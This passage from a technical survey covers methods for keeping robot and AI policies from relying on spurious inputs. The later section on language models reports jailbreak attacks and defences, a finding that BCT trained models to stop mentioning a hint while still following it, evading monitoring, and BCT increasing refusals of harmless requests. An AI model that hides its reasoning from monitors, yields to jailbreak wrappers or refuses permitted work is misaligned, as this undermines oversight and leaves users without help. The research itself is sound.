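A single limit treats all action components alike, although a robot may need quick ankles and gentle hands. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, replace the number with a matrix, K_LCP, and require

JJᵀ ≼ K_LCP K_LCPᵀ

The symbol ≼ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix therefore limits how sensitive each combination of action components can be. An ordinary Lipschitz limit is the special case in which this limit is the same in every direction.

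Suppose a policy has two action components and the budget allows them sensitivities of 1 and 3. A policy with sensitivities of 0.5 and 2.5 is within the budget, but one with 2.5 and 0.5 exceeds it because its first component is over the limit of 1. A single limit on the largest sensitivity could not separate these policies, since that value is 2.5 for both.

He and Nakamura's basic penalty uses the largest eigenvalue, v, of JJᵀ − K_LCP K_LCPᵀ. The penalty is v² when v is positive and zero otherwise, a shape engineers call a hinge. The first policy has eigenvalues of 0.25 − 1 and 6.25 − 9, both negative, so its penalty is 0. The second policy's largest eigenvalue is 6.25 − 1 = 5.25, so its penalty is about 27.6. LCP, by contrast, keeps reducing sensitivity however low it already is.

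The budget distinguishes between directions of action but not between inputs. A similar limit on JᵀJ would distinguish between inputs, so it could restrict the drone's response to its lamp without restricting its response to height.

#### From sensitivity to stiffness

To choose the matrix, He and Nakamura connect it to stiffness, the force with which a robot resists being pushed out of position. On their humanoid, the policy sets target joint angles and a low-level controller pulls each joint towards its target like a damped spring. If someone pushes the joints by a small amount δq, the springs alone resist with a torque of K_p δq, where K_p is the spring stiffness. But the policy also observes the movement, and shifts its targets by αJδq, where α is a fixed scale for its actions and J is now the Jacobian with respect to joint positions only. The combined stiffness is

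K_eq = K_p(I − αJ)

where I is the identity matrix. Take a single joint with a spring stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and an α of 0.25, the value in the experiments. A policy that ignores the push has J = 0, and the joint keeps its stiffness of 100. If J is 2, the target gives way by half of the push and the stiffness falls to 50. If J is −2, the target moves against the push and the stiffness rises to 150.

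An ordinary Lipschitz penalty penalises policy gradients of 2 and −2 equally and pushes both towards 0, where the joint has its spring's stiffness of 100. It cannot make the joint softer than that. A soft robot needs a policy that responds in the right direction when the robot is pushed, so making the policy less sensitive is a different goal from making the robot gentle.

He and Nakamura therefore apply the limit to the combined stiffness. The method, called SILC, works as follows:

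1. The designer chooses the maximum stiffness for a part of the body. One setting for the centre of mass allows 200 newtons per metre horizontally and 20,000 vertically.
2. The program uses the robot's geometry to convert this into a maximum joint stiffness, K_max. The conversion depends on which feet are on the ground, which the simulator reports during training.
3. The program factorises K_max as LLᵀ and calculates n, the largest singular value of L⁻¹K_p(I − αJ).
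4. The loss includes a coefficient times (n − 1)² if n is above 1, and nothing otherwise.

The printed formula is stricter than the description. For a single joint, L is √K_max, so the penalty begins when the stiffness exceeds the square root of the budget, which is less than the budget when the budget is above 1.

#### Tests on a humanoid

He and Nakamura trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. They compared SILC with an ordinary Lipschitz limit of 2, the lowest at which the robot remained stable, and with a baseline policy that had neither limit. The table shows averages over 1,024 simulated environments in which the robot walked at randomly chosen speeds. Lower values are better for every metric.

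| Policy | Action jitter (× 10⁴) | Joint-velocity jitter (× 10⁵) | Torque jitter (× 10⁵) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.13 | 1.68 | 5.35 | 7.58 |
| Single Lipschitz limit | 3.52 | 1.74 | 4.47 | 5.09 |
| SILC, soft setting | 3.19 | 2.03 | 5.04 | 4.99 |
| SILC, stiff setting | 3.08 | 1.97 | 4.89 | 4.77 |

SILC had the smoothest actions, but the joints themselves moved less smoothly than under the single limit or the baseline. He and Nakamura explain that the legs work harder to keep the robot balanced while its body gives way. They also write that SILC uses more energy than the single limit, although their averages show slightly less. The energy figures vary too much between environments to support either conclusion. The baseline was also a weak comparison, because the researchers had removed its penalty on action jitter and cut its other smoothing rewards to a tenth.

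SILC is better judged by whether the robot becomes as soft as the designer asked. He and Nakamura hung a constant 40-newton load on the simulated robot's hand. The measured stiffness was about 1,000 newtons per metre with a limit of 1,000, and about 400 with a limit of 200. The designer can therefore adjust the softness, but the penalty does not enforce the limit exactly. In a second test, a brief push to the pelvis produced different movements under the soft and stiff settings. The paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about under which setting the robot returned to its original position.

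The researchers dropped a 2.5 kg weight tied by a rope to the real robot's hand. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds under SILC and 2.4 seconds under the baseline. When the robot stepped on foam pads, SILC reduced the typical rotation rate of its body from 0.472 to 0.247. These are large improvements, but the reported real-robot tests do not include the single Lipschitz limit, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from using a matrix.

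SILC also limits only the policy's response to joint positions, so the policy can still react sharply to joint velocities or any other input. The designer cannot change the stiffness budget while the robot is running. He and Nakamura leave damping, which determines how quickly oscillations die away, to future work.

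## Penalising reliance on inputs the designer has named

A designer who knows that certain inputs should not matter can remove them or penalise the policy's reliance on them, and leave the rest alone. In a state vector, a list of measured quantities such as joint angles, the designer may need to name only one entry. Identifying the irrelevant pixels in a camera image is harder because they change from frame to frame.

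### Removing the input

The simplest approach is to delete the input. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with CausalPPO, a version of PPO whose policy and critic receive only the inputs the designer has marked as relevant.

The test task is CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the maximum return is 500. Its four usual inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The researchers added eight more, which signalled the best action during training but carried only random noise afterwards. Ordinary PPO received all 12 inputs, and CausalPPO received the original four.

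| Pole | Method | Return, training conditions | Return, extra inputs are noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PPO | 416 | 15 |
| Standard | CausalPPO | 500 | 500 |
| Twice as long | PPO | 460 | 23 |
| Twice as long | CausalPPO | 487 | 487 |
| Three times as heavy | PPO | 490 | 14 |
| Three times as heavy | CausalPPO | 346 | 347 |

CausalPPO's scores in the last two columns are equal because its mask keeps the extra inputs from reaching the policy. The mask lowered the training score with the heavy pole, where CausalPPO scored 346 and PPO scored 490. PPO could get the answer from the extra inputs, while CausalPPO had to learn to balance the pole from its motion in the same 50,000 steps.

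The researchers created the eight misleading inputs themselves, so they knew which inputs to remove. Their experiment confirms how badly PPO can fail when a shortcut breaks, but it does not test whether a designer could identify the shortcut in a real task. They also did not compare the mask with a penalty.

A program can apply a similar mask to images. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, detect the objects in each frame of an Atari game and black out everything else. They tested this on Pong, where ordinary agents rely on the opponent's paddle, by making the opponent stop whenever the ball moved towards the agent. The ordinary agent's score fell from 21 to −4.38, while the agent with masked images still scored 20.

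This is surprising, because the mask leaves the opponent's paddle visible. The researchers suggest that the network's convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, give more weight to the ball because it touches the agent's own paddle. An agent that received a list of object positions instead of an image scored −21, the worst possible result. Delfosse and colleagues' object lists worked only because they left out the opponent.

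### Penalising one column of the Jacobian

A gentler approach keeps the input but penalises its column of the policy Jacobian. The idea comes from work on classifiers by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. To the usual prediction loss they add

λ × Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)²

where x_nd is input d of example n and p_nk is the predicted probability of class k. The designer sets A_nd to 1 if that input should not matter in that example, and to 0 otherwise. For a policy with continuous actions, the equivalent is λ times the squared length of the input's column, or λw₂² for the drone's lamp. If every entry of A is 1, the term penalises sensitivity to all inputs, as a smoothness penalty does.

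Because A can differ between examples, the designer can exempt states in which an input is useful from the penalty. For example, in Gajcin and Dusparic's driving task, the designer could penalise reliance on the vehicle ahead only at red lights.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. With a penalty on the square's pixels, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same network's score on digits without squares.

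Engineers usually choose λ for the best accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out data contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. In their test, a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but much larger values reduced the network to random guessing. They prefer penalising reliance on the named inputs to deleting those inputs because the designer's labels may be imprecise.

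*Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar penalty to reinforcement learning. Its method, DIGR, trains a new policy to copy the actions of an already trained one. The program makes a blur-based saliency map of the original policy, then penalises the new policy's gradient at every pixel whose saliency is at most a tenth of the map's maximum. Before applying the penalty, the program divides each gradient by the largest one in the image, so shrinking the whole Jacobian evenly would not lower the penalty.

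In a grid world where a red agent fetches a green object, the total saliency on empty floor fell from 278 to 0, while that on the agent and the object rose from 56 to 73. The new policies performed about as well as the originals in this task, Breakout and simulated driving. They also withstood adversarial attacks better in the two tasks where the researchers tested this.

However, DIGR uses the original policy to choose which pixels to exempt from the penalty. If that policy relies on a scoreboard, blurring the scoreboard changes its actions, so DIGR exempts those pixels and the new policy learns to rely on them too. To prevent this, an expert would have to mark the pixels instead, which Xing and colleagues mention as an option.

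Adding noise to the named input during training has much the same effect as a column penalty, but does not require the program to differentiate any gradients. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) prove that the two effects match for classifiers when the noise is small, apart from an extra term that depends on the network's curvature. The match is exact for a linear policy trained on squared error, where noise with variance λ on the lamp reading adds λw₂² to the average loss.

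### Penalising differences between counterfactual pairs

A gradient describes the policy's response to very small changes, so it can miss a strong dependence on large ones. Suppose the drone's policy is

a = 3x₁ + 4g(x₂), where g(x₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−40(x₂ − 0.5)))

The function g is close to 0 when the lamp is off (x₂ = 0) and close to 1 when it is on (x₂ = 1). If the lamp is on throughout training, the slope of g there is less than one ten-millionth, so the column penalty is practically zero, even though switching the lamp off still removes 4 units of thrust. The penalty is especially likely to miss reliance on inputs with only two values, such as the colour signal in the T-Maze, because training never includes values from the steep region between them.

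A counterfactual-pair penalty avoids the problem by comparing the actions themselves:

λ × D(π(·|s), π(·|s′))

Here s′ is a copy of s in which the program has changed only the named feature, and D measures the difference between the two action distributions. If D is the squared difference between the mean actions, the pair with the lamp on and off contributes 4² = 16. For a linear policy, a pair whose lamp readings differ by d contributes (w₂d)², which is the column penalty multiplied by d². Apart from this factor, the two penalties differ only when the policy is nonlinear.

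Single features of an image are hard to edit, so researchers usually alter the whole image in a way that should not change the correct action, such as blending in an unrelated photograph. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) adds a KL divergence term to SAC's actor loss that penalises differences between the policy's action distributions on the original and altered images.

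Sun and colleagues tested agents on five simulated control tasks, replacing the plain background used in training with moving videos. Adding the KL term to an agent that already had related penalties on its critic raised average return from 733 to 819. They justify the term with a bound on the return lost in the new environment. The bound as printed cannot hold in general, because it shrinks to zero as the discount factor does, and a policy can lose reward in a single step even then. Zhang and colleagues' bound for false observations supports the method better.

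### Saliency-guided Q-networks

Another approach steers the network's attention towards a limited set of pixels. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, use the agent's own saliency maps to choose them. Their method, SGQN, builds on SAC. The critic has an encoder, which compresses the image into a list of features, and a second network that estimates the return Q from those features and an action. Training adds these steps:

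1. Calculate how strongly each pixel affects Q, and mark a fixed share of the pixels with the highest values.
2. Black out all the other pixels to make a masked image.
3. Add λ times the squared difference between Q for the original image and Q for the masked image to the critic's loss. This penalises reliance on unmarked pixels.
4. Blend the original image with a random photograph and pass the result through the encoder. From the resulting features, train an extra network to predict which pixels step 1 marked in the clean image. This also trains the encoder to keep track of the important pixels when their surroundings change.

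The third step sharpens the saliency maps, which gives the fourth step better targets. The fourth step in turn improves the features the critic uses to calculate the next maps.

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five control tasks with a fixed background and tested them with other backgrounds. The easy test replaced only the background, while the hard test also replaced the floor and removed the shadows. The table shows average returns out of a maximum of 1,000.

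| Agent | Training background | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with masked-image penalty | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN, both parts | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The combination performed about twice as well as either part alone on the hard test. The best earlier method, SVEA, which trains the critic on both original and altered images, averaged 468 on the same test.

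Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the first saliency maps are reasonably good. That assumption was plausible in these tasks, because a background that never changes cannot help predict the reward. The timer in Sonic does help predict it, so a saliency map would probably mark the timer as important, and the penalty would then strengthen the agent's reliance on it. SGQN's results are therefore good evidence of resistance to new distractions, but they provide little evidence about spurious features that were useful in training.

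### Later visual methods

Sun and colleagues' full method, SCPL, applies the masked-image penalty to altered images as well as originals. It also trains the encoder to predict the next features and the reward. SCPL averaged 853 on the hard test, compared with 747 for SGQN.

Sun and colleagues also trained a simulated car in clear weather at noon and measured how far it drove without a collision in five other combinations of weather and light. SCPL's average distance was 352, compared with 208 for SGQN. But SCPL's average was still about 45% below the 643 it reached in the training conditions.

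*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that plan by predicting several steps ahead with a learned model. An unfamiliar background distorts the agent's features, and the errors grow with each predicted step. VIGOR blends unrelated photographs into half of the images in each training batch and penalises the model if its predictions differ from the features of the real next images, which it alters only by shifting them a few pixels. It does not use saliency maps.

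Park and colleagues tested seven kinds of visual change. Across six control tasks, VIGOR's average return was 778, compared with 599 for the same planning agent without it and 752 for the best competing method. The advantage was larger on four robot-arm tasks, where the average return was 132 with VIGOR, 40 without it and 92 for the best competing method. Two other kinds of image alteration also worked well in place of blending. But all three change an image's appearance rather than its geometry, and Park and colleagues report that camera rotations remain difficult.

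### What it costs to ignore a useful input

If a named input carries real information, ignoring it makes the policy worse. Suppose the right action is x₁ + 0.5x₂, where the inputs are independent and have unit variance. If the designer removes x₂, the best policy is x₁, which omits the 0.5x₂ term and has a mean squared error of 0.25.

With a penalty of λw₂² instead, w₁ stays at 1 and w₂ minimises

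(w₂ − 0.5)² + λw₂²

The solution is w₂ = 0.5/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, w₂ is 0.25 and the error is 0.0625, a quarter of the error from removing the input. As λ grows, the penalised policy approaches the masked one.

The better choice depends on how likely the connection is to change after training. The table gives the mean squared error if the connection holds, if x₂ becomes irrelevant so that the right action is x₁, and if the effect of x₂ reverses.

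| Policy | w₂ | Connection holds | x₂ becomes irrelevant | Effect of x₂ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| x₂ removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If x₂ becomes irrelevant with probability p and otherwise keeps its meaning, the average error is lowest when w₂ = 0.5(1 − p), which corresponds to λ = p/(1 − p). The best λ is therefore 1 when p is 50% and 9 when p is 90%. Removing x₂ completely is best only if the designer is certain that it will become irrelevant.

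The Atari game Riverraid is an example of this drawback. The player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks, but Blüml and colleagues' object masks remove the river from the image. In the original game, the masked agent scored 7,939 and the ordinary agent 7,849. In a variant called Linear River, the masked agent scored only 2,904, while the ordinary agent scored 6,689. The masked agent had presumably learned a route that suited the original river and could not see that the banks had moved.

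Even a noisy input can be worth keeping if it reflects something important that the policy cannot observe directly. In a simulated drug-dosing task by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, the right dose depended on the patient's hidden sensitivity to the drug. A policy that received a noisy estimate of this sensitivity earned an average reward of 0.703, compared with 0.431 for a policy without the estimate.

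### Proxies for the named input

A policy can still use the information in a removed input if other inputs encode it. Suppose the right action is again x₁ + 0.5x₂, but the two inputs now have a correlation of 0.8. Without x₂, the best policy is 1.4x₁, because x₁ partly stands in for the missing input. Its training error is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a policy that keeps a weight of 1 on x₁. If the correlation later disappears, the error of the 1.4x₁ policy rises to 0.41, while the other policy's error stays at 0.25.

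Proxies can be hard to detect. Pal and colleagues examined Chroma-VAE, an image-classification method meant to confine a shortcut to one group of features so that the group can be discarded. A classifier that compared images by the distance between their remaining features was robust to the shortcut, but logistic regression and small neural networks largely were not. The remaining features still contained the shortcut at a smaller scale, and the networks could compensate by learning larger weights.

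A policy with memory can also infer a hidden variable from noisy hints. In four small tasks, da Costa Cunha and colleagues hid a two-valued variable from the agent but gave it such hints. A single hint indicated the correct value only 55–65% of the time, but a network that read the whole sequence of hints, actions and rewards identified it every time. The researchers wanted the agent to recover this variable. If a designer had masked the variable because it was misleading, the same ability would let the policy recover it despite the mask.

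Column penalties have the same weakness. Suppose the drone also has a sensor for the lamp's reflection in a window, x₃, and that all three inputs are equal throughout training. A penalty on w₂ removes the direct response to the lamp, but any w₁ and w₃ that add up to 7 still fit the training data exactly. If training sets both to 3.5, the drone loses half its thrust when the lamp goes out, as it did under the smoothness penalty.

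Counterfactual pairs can help here if the designer edits the simulated scene instead of the input vector. Switching off the simulated lamp also removes its reflection, so the penalty covers the combined response to both and shifts weight onto height. This works only for proxies that the named feature causes. In the T-Maze, the proxy for the colour signal was the agent's location, and changing the signal would not move the agent.

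## Misleading cues in language-model agents and instruction-following robots

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is a prompt, and its action is the response, which it generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward may depend, for example, on whether the response answers a maths question correctly. The reinforcement-learning methods in this section build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group average.

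A tag or stray phrase in a prompt can be a spurious feature, just as a scoreboard can in a video game. Like the colour signal in the T-Maze, a tag has only two values, so a gradient penalty is likely to miss it. Researchers instead compare the model's behaviour on whole prompts with and without the cue, or penalise the behaviour that the cue triggers.

### A tag that triggers web searches

The agent in *Spurious Tool Use* was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that could call a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Its training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths questions, which usually benefit from Python. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

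The researchers added a cue to all the factual questions and to none of the maths questions. They tried three cues in separate training runs: a line naming a made-up web index, a tag reading REFERENCE, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these shows whether a question needs a search. They then measured the cue's effect on the search rate using counterfactual pairs of maths questions, with and without the cue. The maths questions in training came from DeepMath, while GSM8K was new to the agent.

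| Cue | DeepMath, without → with cue | GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| REFERENCE | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. For agents trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

Accuracy can hide this fault. The web-index cue made searches on GSM8K over 40 times as frequent, but accuracy was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it. An agent can run a pointless search, ignore the results and still earn the full reward, so training does little to discourage the habit.

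The reverse experiment had a different result. The researchers added programming cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the maths questions and checked whether the agent made needless Python calls on factual ones. On questions from the training source, these calls increased by at most 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 for an agent trained without the cue.

They attribute the difference to competence, arguing that the agent formed a false association only with the tool it had learned to use well. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

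Weaker programming cues could also explain the result, so the researchers swapped the two sets of cues. When programming cues accompanied the factual questions, they raised searches on maths questions by at most 3.5 points. The tool and task were unchanged, so the cue's meaning matters. The evidence on competence is less direct, because search was the only tool the agent learned to use well and it differs from Python in other ways. Training until the agent also improved at maths would be a better test.

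A cue can increase searches even when it is imperfectly associated with the task. The answer-tag cue increased searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when all the cued training questions called for search, by 11.7 points when 80% did, and by zero when 70% did. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

### A penalty for unnecessary tool calls

To remove the habit, the researchers changed the reward:

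total reward = task reward − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

For each call, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, receives the question, the type of tool and the agent's input, and assesses whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. A correct answer earns 0.5 with one unnecessary search and −0.5 with three, which is less than a wrong answer earns with no tool calls.

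With this penalty, the search rate on maths questions was at most 0.3%, whether or not the cue was present. Accuracy with the cue rose in all six combinations of cue and test set, for example from 83.0% to 92.8% on GSM8K with the web-index cue.

The penalty applies to the decision to call a tool, not to the cue, so the designer does not need to know which tag is misleading. But the method relies on the judge, and the agent keeps the habit if the judge is too lenient or loses useful calls if it is too strict. A small agent may also need a tool that a more competent model could do without.

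The researchers report the penalty's results only on maths questions, where searching is rarely useful. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would do equally well on them. Results on factual questions would show whether the agent still searches when it helps.

### Consistency training

If the designer can add or remove the cue, training can target its effect directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this for two kinds of cue. The first is a user's stated opinion, which a model may tend to agree with even when it is wrong (sycophancy). The second is text wrapped around a harmful request, such as a role-play scenario, that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse (a jailbreak).

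They compared two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, has two steps:

1. Give the model the clean prompt, without the cue, and record its response.
2. Add the cue to the prompt and train the model to produce the recorded response.

The second step minimises −log π(y|wrapped prompt), where y is the recorded response. Averaged over the original model's responses to the clean prompt, this loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from that response distribution to the new model's distribution on the wrapped prompt. BCT is therefore a counterfactual-pair penalty that holds the clean-prompt distribution fixed. It is supervised training, although the model supplies its own target responses.

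Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's internal activations instead of its responses. It penalises the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, over the text that both prompts end with. ACT does not use a reward either.

Both methods reduced sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, resisted a user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Both also slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted 86.0% of the time, improved to 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT, but its accuracy fell by one to three points.

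BCT defended against jailbreaks much better than ACT, but it also made the model answer fewer harmless requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT. Every target response in the jailbreak training was a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse more often as well as to ignore the jailbreak wrapping. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce this effect.

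Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it does not, the method spreads the bad behaviour to more prompts.

### Matching rates instead of whole responses

BCT discourages any difference from the clean response, including a remark that the prompt contains a hint. A model can therefore learn to stop mentioning the hint while still following it, which makes its reasoning harder to monitor. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in both models trained with BCT.

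Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning. The program samples many responses to each prompt and calculates how often the model gives the answer that the cue suggests. If this rate is p with the cue and q without it, each response to the cued prompt earns

reward = −(p − q)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rates are 40% with the cue and 5% without it. A response that gives the suggested answer then earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns 0.14. Once the rates match, every reward is zero. The model can mention the cue without losing any reward.

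On cue types not seen in training, RMCT reduced cue-following about as much as BCT on one model and more on the other. It mostly preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, though GPT OSS 20B mentioned the trained cue less often. RMCT needed only 64 training questions, versus about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses per question.

### Cues that are sometimes right

A user's suggestion can also be correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with BCT, ACT, RMCT and a fourth method that matches the model's attention patterns. They took questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue, and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. All four methods made the models less likely to follow both kinds of suggestion, by about the same amount. The drop for correct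 suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than for wrong ones.

This follows from the training objective, which is lowest when the model ignores the cue completely. Using the correct answers to choose BCT's targets did not solve the problem, because it mostly weakened BCT's effect on right and wrong cues alike.

The training's effect also depended on the cue's position. Every training cue came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue-following. RMCT depended much less on position in one of the two models. Training BCT with cues in several positions made it work at the end of the prompt too, but halved its effect at the front in one model.

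Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, changed the data instead. They used reinforcement learning on questions that included a claim such as "90% of people choose X", and made the claim correct exactly half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point, plus a bonus b if the claim was wrong. The penalty was b for following a wrong claim and c for answering wrongly when the claim was right.

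On the test questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose in all three conditions:

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Correct claim | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Wrong claim | 70.1% | 83.3% |

Before training, a correct claim raised accuracy by 6.8 points and a wrong one lowered it by 6.9. After training, a correct claim raised it by 7.5 points, but a wrong one lowered it by only 1.1. The balance of correct and wrong claims in the training data seems to matter. When the model trained only on wrong claims, the share of answers that stayed the same after the researchers added a correct claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, which suggests that the model had learned to oppose the claim.

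The extra reward terms can upset this balance. With two options, a model that has no idea of the answer earns (1 − b)/2 on average by following the claim and (1 + b − c)/2 by opposing it. These are equal only if c = 2b. Otherwise, the claim helps predict the reward even though it does not help predict the answer.

Supervised training on the same questions raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy under wrong claims to 80.5%, close to the reinforcement-learning result, but reduced the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy without a claim from 84.3% to 52.1%.

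### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that receives camera images and an instruction in words. The policy should use the instruction to determine which task to do and the images to determine how to do it. But if each task in the training data has its own background or camera angle, the policy can identify the task from the images and ignore the instruction.

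In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots follow a misleading cue instead of the instruction. In one experiment, the instruction to place a block on the left always came with a brown background in training, and the instruction to place it on the right came with a white one. The researchers then tested each instruction with the other background. The shortcut rate is the percentage of these trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the background instead of the instruction.

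Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the policy's visual features. The total loss is

loss = action loss + w × classification loss

The classifier learns to reduce the classification loss. A gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the visual part of the policy, so that part learns to increase the loss. The policies learn from human or scripted demonstrations through supervised training, not reinforcement learning.

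The table gives results before and after scrubbing. π₀, π₀.₅ and the SmolVLA versions are existing robot policies or variants of them.

| Policy | Cue | Success, crossed cues | Shortcut rate | Success, training cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Camera angle, simulated | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π₀ | Camera angle, simulated | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π₀.₅ | Camera angle, simulated | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
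| π₀ | Background, simulated | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| π₀.₅ | Background, simulated | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | Cup colour and towel, real robot | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

Scrubbing worked well on most policies but was unreliable on π₀.₅. In the camera-angle test, it failed in one of three training runs, leaving a shortcut rate of about 90%. The real-robot result comes from one training run per condition. SmolVLA, trained on the same data, took no shortcuts in the camera-angle test even without scrubbing, so the choice of network also affects whether a policy takes shortcuts.

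The visual features still contain the cue after training with scrubbing, since the researchers could train a new classifier to identify the task from them. They suggest that the features keep changing during training as the visual part evades the classifier, which makes the instruction the more reliable guide to the task.

They also directly penalised the policy's attention to the image. This worked for the SmolVLA policies, but π₀ kept a shortcut rate of 68%, even though the instruction now influenced its internal representation of the task far more than the image did. This is a further reason not to treat attention as a measure of reliance.

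The designer has to label the tasks and choose w, but does not have to name the misleading background. Gerigk and colleagues chose w for each policy partly by how well the policy did on crossed cues. A designer who did not know the cue could not choose w this way, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. Each test involved only two tasks.

### Penalising a model for ignoring its image

Models that answer questions about pictures can also rely too little on the picture. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO and found that 67% came from misreading the image, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not specifically encourage the model to use the picture.

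Their method, PAPO, also uses reinforcement learning. It blacks out about 60% of the image at random and compares the probabilities of the same response with the full and the masked image:

loss = task loss − λ × KL(π(·|question, image) ‖ π(·|question, masked image))

The minus sign reverses the usual penalty. Consistency training makes the two distributions more alike, while PAPO pushes them apart.

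Across eight benchmarks, PAPO improved average accuracy by a relative 4.4% to 5.5% for all but one combination of model and training algorithm. The exception gained 17.5%, which overstates the typical benefit because the comparison model's training had collapsed in its later stages. Errors in reading the image fell by 30.5%.

This term is riskier than an ordinary penalty because KL divergence has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it without improving the answers. With λ at 0.02, a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9%. At 0.04, its accuracy collapsed to 34.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02 and began to produce unrelated words in its reasoning. Penalising randomness in the responses under both the full and the masked image prevented this collapse, but training at 0.04 still failed.

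PAPO's training term encourages reliance on the image as a whole, without distinguishing relevant parts from irrelevant ones. If a robot had learned to identify its task from a towel in the background, the same term could strengthen its reliance on the towel.

### Shortcuts in the learned reward

In the tool-use experiments, the reward identified right answers, and the fault lay in how the policy chose its actions. The reward can also contain a shortcut. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns to score responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. If people usually preferred the longer response, the reward model may learn to give longer responses higher scores. A policy trained on that reward will write long responses even if it uses its prompt well. Penalising the policy's reliance on parts of the prompt would not correct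 the reward.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply the penalty to the reward model instead. The usual loss for a pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred response, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. Their method, PRISM, measures possible shortcuts such as length, tone and sycophancy, and makes two changes:

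- It adds a penalty on the squared correlation between the reward and each shortcut feature across a batch of responses.
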